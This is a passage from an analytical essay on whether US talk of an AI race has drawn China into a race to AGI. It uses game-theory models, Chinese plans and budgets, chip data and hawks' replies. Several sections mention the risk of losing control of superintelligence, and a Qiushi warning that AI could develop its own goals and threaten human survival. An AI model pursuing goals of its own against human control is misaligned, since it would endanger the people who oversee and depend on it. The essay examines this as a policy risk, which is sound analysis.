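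If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than that of restraint. A country will then race even if it is certain that the other will not, so speeches make no difference, whether hostile or friendly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. When racing alone is worth 3, the situation is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other enough.

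Much of the argument between cooperation advocates and hawks is thus about the payoffs. Even in the coordination game, talk changes a government's decision only if its trust is near the threshold. A government whose trust fell from 95 to 60 percent would still hold back, and one whose trust fell from 40 to 20 percent would already have been racing.

Talk can also change the payoffs leaders expect. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about the prize, not about whether China is hostile. If a Chinese official accepts it and comes to value racing alone at 5 rather than 3, no American promise of restraint will persuade that official to hold back. Boasting about the size of the prize could therefore do more lasting damage than calling China an enemy, since inspections might restore trust but would not make the prize look smaller.

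The two countries may have different payoffs. If racing alone is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, China will race regardless, and the United States will get 0 if it holds back. This is a simple case of Jervis's failure of deterrence, and it is the outcome hawks fear.

### Which game fits AI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each game would apply. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Reaching AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a baseline country facing an accelerating rival has a chance *x*, below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the system, misuse or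 a war.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game. Suppose that coming first (*A*) is worth 10, coming second (*B*) is worth 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain is then 2. With a shared cost of 1, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. With a shared cost of 3, mutual caution is stable.

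These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival for caution to be worthwhile. A country that holds back avoids the shared harm, *c*, only if its rival holds back too, because the rival's haste endangers both. Caution is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the rival will hold back, multiplied by *c*, exceeds the gain from accelerating. If the gain is 2 and the harm is 3, a country must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back. If the harm is 10, it must be only more than 20 percent confident. A government can therefore stay cautious despite a good deal of hostile rhetoric if it greatly fears an AI catastrophe, but not if it fears one only slightly more than it wants the prize.

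The RAND game leaves out talk because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it in the same way. They list differing perceptions as something future work could add. Their game can help identify conditions in which rhetoric might matter, but it is not evidence that rhetoric has influenced anyone.

They also analyse a version with many rounds, in which both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round and ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is probably some way off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, since cheating then puts a long stream of benefits at risk. If AGI seems imminent, the final prize counts for more. So if people who want a joint agreement persuade governments that AGI is close, they could make an agreement look more necessary but also, if those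 governments doubt the danger, harder to keep.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result by focusing on the chance that the winner loses control of its own superintelligence. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds it, and that a country that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. The post cites estimates of 10 percent or more from both Dario Amodei and Elon Musk.

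The severity of losing the race does not affect that threshold, but it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before restraining itself. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent and losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should restrain itself when it is more than about 44 percent confident that the rival will too. If losing is twice as bad, the figure rises to about 55 percent. Rhetoric that stresses how bad losing would be can therefore undermine restraint even where restraint is possible.

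The post quotes the contrary view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks arms control in a close race would be very unstable. A lead of a few months might become permanent, so each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement. This in effect assumes an enormous gap between first and second place. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare think the gap is small, since AI knowledge leaks and rivals copy it quickly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. They think the two countries therefore face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies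 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a newer RAND model, also finds that dangers which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The coordination game fits the race to AGI fairly well if AGI built in haste would be as dangerous as many AI researchers think, but it fits competition over market share and ordinary military uses of AI much less well. A company that sells more chatbots in Indonesia does not expose both countries to a shared disaster, so governments have reason to compete for such markets whether or not anyone talks of a race.

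Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter more here than its actual size. A government that regards loss of control as science fiction will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has declared its desire for global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. On their account, Washington may not think it is in the game that would make restraint stable.

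### What racers give up in safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) examines how rivalry affects countries that are already racing. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much each team would mind another's success. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

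Greater enmity between teams either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged, and adding teams usually does the same. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

Two teams have maximum enmity, and their capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to about 67 percent, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to drop nearly all precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a wide lead can be careful, but narrow leads are more common. Halving the enmity eliminates the danger when neither capability is known and reduces it to about 42 percent when both are public.

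Race talk can affect both quantities, because it increases enmity and often comes with claims that the other country is only months behind. A leader who believed such a claim would cut precautions whether or not it was true. Even people who think the competition is unavoidable therefore have a reason to be careful about rhetoric, since the danger depends on how the countries race as well as on whether they do.

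Abraham and colleagues point out that the model does not explain why anyone would invest in the race to begin with. It also seems to conflict with their advice that countries should share information and verify each other's promises. But knowing that a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down builds trust, while knowing that a rival in an open race has almost caught up encourages recklessness. In practice, an inspector might learn both at once, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities could get in the way of building trust.

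### The dangers of the talk and the dangers of the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Talk can do damage even if no race follows. If a legislature drops a sound safety rule for fear that China will pull ahead, the public loses its protection whether or not China was trying to. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of ambitious national goals. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that might encourage cooperation.

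Ó hÉigeartaigh takes a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). The fiction, in his view, is that China is already racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him calling it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely. If such a decisive lead is possible, the fiction is dangerous because it could draw China into a contest that it had not entered, rather than merely waste money.

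Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose such a contest and that the contest might lead to war. AI would speed up military decisions and leave less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about the idea that one power would attack to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and leaders may not take superintelligence seriously until it is close. They think the risk of an attack would grow if one side could see the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

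The third risk is that people lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for safety research, takes money and staff away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. It also raises the amount of danger officials will accept. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang had themselves done much to spread the idea that America must win.

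The argument about these three risks is stronger than the argument that talk would bring them about. Rendall and colleagues say that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, citing an essay in which Werner reasons about what Chinese leaders would logically do. They also agree with *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, an earlier paper by two of them, that a race to AGI had not yet begun, so talk of a race had not yet produced one.

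A hawk can accept that talk of a race produces one and still want the United States to race. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claims that the case for racing requires. AI must be able to give a state a decisive advantage, it must be good for the United States to have that advantage, and the United States must be able to gain it soon enough. Racing must also remain its best option after China has reacted. Many advocates avoid this last claim by saying that China would race anyway. Those who think the United States would win even a race it had started don't need that argument, but they must explain why winning would be worth the added risk of war and accidents. If neither country gains a decisive advantage, they could end up in something like the Cold War's nuclear standoff, though with more advanced weapons and less trust between them.

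### Where the chain can break

Governments know that speeches are weak evidence of what a rival will do. A senator can promise to beat China without giving anything up, and Chinese analysts can see as easily as American ones that a company warning about China also wants a tax break. Professional analysts look instead at budgets, construction and trade rules, and by those measures American policy has been less focused on beating China than American speeches have. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Given this record, an analyst in Beijing might reasonably discount the speeches.

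Chinese leaders may also have concluded years earlier that Washington meant to hold their country back. If so, more speeches about a race would have changed little, because those leaders already distrusted the United States.

These objections apply mainly to the idea that words alone alarm Beijing. Race talk can also persuade Americans to take actions that no foreign government would ignore. The Chinese countermeasures Werner lists include a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund and limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. She presents them as retaliation for American trade restrictions rather than for speeches. If race talk helped produce those restrictions, it affected China indirectly, through Congress and the Commerce Department.

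The recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI is the clearest case of this indirect route. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noticed that the congressional commission that made it offered no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. A programme on that scale would be hard to hide or explain away. Even Chinese leaders who had ignored all talk of a race would have good reason to respond to it, and softer language from Washington would not reassure them while the work continued.

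## Has American race talk changed what China does?

Chinese AI policy has changed a great deal since Americans began to describe a race, but American rhetoric is only one possible cause. Washington imposed its chip controls in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and each gave Chinese leaders good reason to rethink their plans. They also had problems at home that AI might ease, and would have wanted robots for that reason even without talk of a race. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, lists a population that has shrunk for four years running, youth unemployment of 19 percent and weak domestic demand.

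To show that the talk itself mattered, critics need dated Chinese reactions that the chip controls do not explain equally well. The best evidence would come from a period when American words and actions moved in opposite directions, and 2025 and 2026 come fairly close. Trump's officials spoke openly of global dominance while loosening some of the chip controls they had inherited. But in April 2025, as The Cairo Review recounts, they also banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. They later allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

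Role-playing exercises are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and companies developing AI. Races usually broke out, deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down, and the losing side often turned to military force. But the designers built the game around race-like conditions, so it cannot show whether talk would start a race.

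### Was China already racing in 2024?

If China was already racing to AGI, American talk cannot have started the race. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the impression that China was already racing when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg, an adviser to the head of the defence contractor Palantir, later became an under secretary of state.

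The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence the same day and described what he found in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article for his newsletter Obsolete. The Commission's report, which had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, contained nothing to support Helberg's claim. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations for an American programme. Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3", described OpenAI as a model, and defined AGI both as matching human ability and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. These errors suggest the commissioners were careless about AI, but they have little bearing on what China wants.

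Lovely's evidence about China was fairly thin. He pointed out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he converted to about $190 billion. One market forecast put the American industry at $224 billion by then, so the Chinese target implied ordinary industrial growth. But a target from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT. A government with a secret AGI programme would not announce it, and a public American report could not include secret intelligence about it. Lovely did not claim that China was definitely not racing.

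The Commission's lack of good evidence for a big Chinese AGI programme is modest evidence that there wasn't one in 2024, though it shows almost nothing about what Chinese leaders were thinking. The commissioners were asking Congress for a wartime-scale effort and had every reason to print good evidence if they had any. A large programme would also be difficult to hide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence analysts could monitor data centres' electricity use, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It also warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

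In a comment on Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West and had just met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an arms race. The leadership was more concerned with chips, Taiwan and demographics, and people were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. This account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's success, but Hsu's earlier views make him a more persuasive witness than a habitual critic of the race narrative would be. Gwern thought that an American AGI would itself start the race, because Xi Jinping would see it and realise his mistake, a scenario in which rhetoric plays little part.

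### Chinese plans and budgets since then

The AI+ Initiative, which the Chinese government published in August 2025, is its most comprehensive AI strategy. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer reports. It aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, education and health care, and VandeHei describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had come out a month earlier. Chinese officials had presumably drafted most of their own document by then, so its omission of AGI does not show how they reacted to the American plan.

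Chinese leaders had more time to respond to American race talk before the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which came 16 months after the Commission's recommendation and eight months after Trump's Action Plan. The plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. On AGI, however, it includes only a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If American talk had persuaded Chinese leaders to compete for AGI, the plan would have been a natural place to commit to it. They might have kept such a decision secret, but five-year plans also guide spending by ministries and provinces, and this one directs it mainly towards using AI.

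Specialists on Chinese policy mostly read these documents as showing that AGI is not China's main goal. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) cites an expert from a leading Chinese university who said that there was some interest in AGI but that it did not drive Party policy. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agrees that Xi sees AI as a tool for many industries, but adds that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

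Chinese AI spending is also far below American levels. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese internet companies to invest $70 billion in data centres that year, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The two figures are not fully comparable, and the Chinese one excludes state spending. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 1 trillion yuan investment plan by the state-owned Bank of China, worth roughly $140 billion. Even if the bank spent all of that in a single year, the Chinese total would be about a third of the American one.

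The Bank of China's plan also shows how hard it is to identify causes. The bank announced it in January 2025, two months after the Commission's recommendation, so a critic could present it as a response to American race talk. But DeepSeek's R1, new American chip rules and Trump's return to office came in the same month, and any or none of them might have encouraged the bank.

Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer calls necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and their rivals still compete with one another for chips. Two changes would make it easier to pool computing power later. The Five-Year Plan centralises control over where data centres go, according to *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026), and in December 2025 China switched on a network that links computing sites in 40 cities.

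### Company heads who want AGI

Chinese companies' AI goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists in September and found that the old certainty that China was not pursuing AGI was weakening. In a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, another leading developer, also gives AGI as its goal, and Brookings counts Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, among those who talk about it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice.

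By late 2026 the talk had moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September, thirty-five Chinese researchers published a roadmap that divides it into five levels, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to fear that a rival's lead of a few months will become permanent.

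Chinese models are strong as well. In July, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei puts the gap with the best American models at about half a year, but cautions that nobody can measure it precisely. Chinese companies also made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose models. Some of this strength may come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, since the labs have also published their own innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

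This is good evidence that Chinese companies want AGI and may be able to compete for it, but much weaker evidence that American race talk gave them the idea. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, told Thompson that the labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to do the difficult work on alignment and security, and expect to build on it themselves. Companies that follow OpenAI this closely don't need American political rhetoric to learn that AGI is valuable.

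American writing about how much the winner of an AI race would gain does reach Chinese readers, however. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"; 余, 2026), a column on the Chinese website Sina, summarised Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay that urged the United States to stay ahead of China. In a discussion of threats to human survival, the column repeats Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by the end of the decade and his picture of chips, power and infrastructure mobilised for a technological contest between nations. It adds that safety measures have lagged far behind. One column cannot show how most Chinese readers, let alone officials, received the essay.

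### Chips and the effect of American actions

Of the changes in Chinese behaviour, the drive to make advanced chips at home is the easiest to connect with the United States, mainly through export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*, the controls and official pressure to buy Chinese hardware have shaped Huawei's strategy. The company makes up for weaker chips by joining many into large systems. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

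Chinese-language state media also dwell on the chip controls. Liu and Widder compared how officials and the public in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after its success. In March 2025 the state news agency Xinhua published an article on its website accusing Washington of trying to strangle China's industrial development. Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Another article described companies breaking through a "technology blockade". On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who cheered DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

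The same problem affects the strongest claims that race talk has already created the race. The Cairo Review says the race to AGI now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the Chinese moves it recounts, such as Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain, were responses to American restrictions, as were the countermeasures Werner lists. Even the effect of those restrictions may be overstated. Kulacki notes that the United States has tried to hold back Chinese technology since 1989, and grants that nobody can know how the industry would have developed otherwise.

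The H200 is a rare case of Washington easing its controls. After it allowed sales of the chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers, Brookings reports. If China sought self-sufficiency only because of current controls, its officials should have welcomed the chips. They may have concluded from the H20 ban that Washington could withdraw its permission at any time, or they may have wanted a domestic industry whatever Washington did. Louder American talk about dominance might have added to their distrust, but the H20 ban was a much stronger reason for it, because Nvidia had designed that chip specifically to comply with US export rules.

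Despite this drive, China remains far behind in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that it cost $6.4 billion and has the capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch put Horinger's capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

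Production will hold China back for years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios shows that Nvidia's total output of computing power would fall only from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly found that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would supply more computing power than China could produce at home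 until 2028 or 2029.

This shortage makes the low spending harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the government does not want to race or that it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less capital. Her explanation fits the evidence, but hawks could also cite it, because it suggests that Chinese restraint might end if chips became plentiful.

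### Chinese replies to American talk

American talk about AI reaches China quickly. Axios reported on 8 September 2026 that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report on their warning, which a Chinese website had carried by the morning of 10 September. China's Foreign Ministry also answered within days when Dario Amodei argued that democracies should slow AI down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Chen reported that on 14 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the same day that worry about China was pushing safety aside in American policy.

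These are dated reactions to American rhetoric, as a test of its effect on China requires, but they are only statements. Guo's statement committed China to nothing, and Chinese officials have an obvious interest in blaming Washington for any lack of cooperation. Still, the statement suggests that talk of keeping a lead can undermine even a proposal for restraint. According to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese experts saw both the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who refused to as trying to contain China. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying a Chinese state newspaper, so the experts' view may not be typical.

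Chinese state media also use race language when it suits them. In February 2025, Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China ahead of the United States. The official tone was softer after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, 梁 (2026) asked whether leading powers could compete and cooperate without their rivalry becoming permanent confrontation.

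American reactions to Chinese progress are much easier to document than Chinese reactions to American race talk. Within days of R1's release, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". A House committee then accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. American politicians openly treat Chinese progress as a reason to act against China. Nobody has produced a Chinese document in which officials cite American race talk as the reason for a budget or a programme. One may exist unpublished, since Beijing releases much less of its internal debate than Washington does.

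The best direct evidence from inside China concerns the debate over safety. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in summer 2025, just as the White House released the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. The remark fits the idea that race talk strengthens hardliners abroad, and the complaint was about the plan's wording rather than chip controls. But it comes from one unnamed person and was relayed to Transformer by Sacks, a critic of the rivalry framing. The participant also had reason to want Americans to soften their language, and Sacks's account mentions no Chinese rule that failed or was weakened as a result.

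Chinese supporters of guardrails do not seem to have lost the argument since then. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that by September 2026 policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers had described. On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan described this as the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, although the article did not call for slowing down. Trump met Xi three days later and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The supporters of guardrails might plausibly have achieved more if Washington had talked less about dominance, but the public evidence is still weak for the larger claim that American talk has drawn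 China into a race to AGI.

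## The hawks' reply: the competition exists regardless

Hawks think China has its own reasons to compete, so they would not expect Chinese documents to cite American speeches. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence will decide the military balance and that "the United States must win". He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades of weapons research in a few years.

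Dario Amodei has made a more cautious case in essays and interviews since October 2024. Between them, he, Aschenbrenner and other hawks rely on four arguments, some much stronger than others.

### China announced its own ambitions

China published its plan for AI leadership in 2017, five months before the first Trump administration released its strategy naming China as a competitor. China's chip policy goes back further. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that Beijing launched its main chip investment fund and Made in China 2025, its programme for advanced manufacturing, years before the American export controls.

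These dates are good evidence against one version of the claim that the rhetoric created the race. If most American speeches about an AI race came after Beijing set out to build a leading AI industry and make its own chips, those speeches cannot have given it the idea.

But wanting a leading industry is different from racing to AGI, and Aschenbrenner distinguished between them. In 2024, seven years after the plan, he was still writing about what would happen "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". So one of the most prominent hawks agreed with critics of the race narrative that Beijing had not yet entered the race to AGI.

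He expected the technology itself to bring China into the race. As AI began to automate software engineering and companies planned trillion-dollar data centres, Chinese leaders, like American leaders, would see that falling behind could weaken their power. He compared China with Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was a serious rival a year and a half later. If he is right, Beijing would have drawn its own conclusions from what American companies were building even if American officials had said nothing about a race.

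This is the hawks' best point about causes. It fits the Chinese companies that now want AGI, since they follow OpenAI's products far more closely than Senate hearings. But it is also awkward for hawks, because if huge data centres are what alarms Beijing, the ones Aschenbrenner wanted built in America would help produce the Chinese effort he feared.

### The rivalry is older than the technology

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, describes the wider rivalry in a conversation with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure, probably so that it could cut off power in a war. It is expanding its nuclear arsenal very quickly, and its claims to Taiwan and to parts of the South and East China Seas conflict with American commitments in Asia. Many Americans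 also think China grew rich by taking their jobs and their companies' inventions. Two countries in this position would compete over any technology that promised military and economic strength.

Kahl grants that a race might be a self-fulfilling prophecy of disaster, but he thinks it would be very hard to stop because it is "so baked in to structures", meaning the rivalry between the two states and the competition among very rich companies. Amodei made a similar argument to the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that the United States and China live in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a bargain, and that by default they would build the technology as fast as they could.

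Some specialists think the rivalry is also about forms of government. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel describes how China's spending on surveillance and control tools has created a large captive market at home and a growing one abroad. He sees no incentive for the two countries to cooperate seriously on how states should use technology, and he wants Washington to offer a democratic alternative.

All this explains why the two countries compete over AI, but not how hard they will compete or which risks they will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other, yet Aschenbrenner himself recalls that they cut their nuclear arsenals substantially in the 1980s. Amodei is skeptical of most kinds of cooperation with China on AI, but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

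The structures also result partly from choices that people could have made differently. Kahl says American strategy turned towards rivalry with China in documents from 2017 and 2018. He is not sure that Trump himself believed in them, and Biden's officials then decided to keep the same approach. Different wording might have affected whether Americans came to treat AGI as the prize, though it would not have removed Chinese malware from American power stations.

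### Saying nothing does not stop a rival

If China is already competing, American restraint may give it the lead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writes that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. American companies can trust that a law will bind all of them, but he told ChinaTalk that nothing similar exists between Washington and Beijing.

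Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and would gain little by secretly building a few more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like an agreement to own no nuclear weapons at all, which a single cheat could exploit.

Aschenbrenner also thought that China could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. In ten years, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He warned that American labs were so easy to infiltrate that they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Companies won't pay for better security unless someone warns of the threat, so hawks can reasonably say that staying silent does harm. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest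 data centres more than chips would, but China turned out to be short of chips.

The fullest reply is *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, and argue that it is against a country's own interest even if AGI is feasible soon and very powerful. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then lower two of them. They value racing together less because it makes catastrophes more likely, and racing alone less because the winner may not gain the power to dominate.

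| What the rival does | Value of restraint | Value of racing, as its advocates see it | Value of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Racing is better under the advocates' numbers, whatever the rival does. Under the revised numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

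Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the rival will hold back if a country does, but only a 40 percent chance if it races. Restraint is then worth 2.1 on average and racing 1.8. If the chance is 70 percent either way, restraint is still worth 2.1, but racing is worth 2.4. On these payoffs, the case for restraint depends on whether it influences the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a country that races persuades its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint safety work, which would make mutual restraint worth more than 3.

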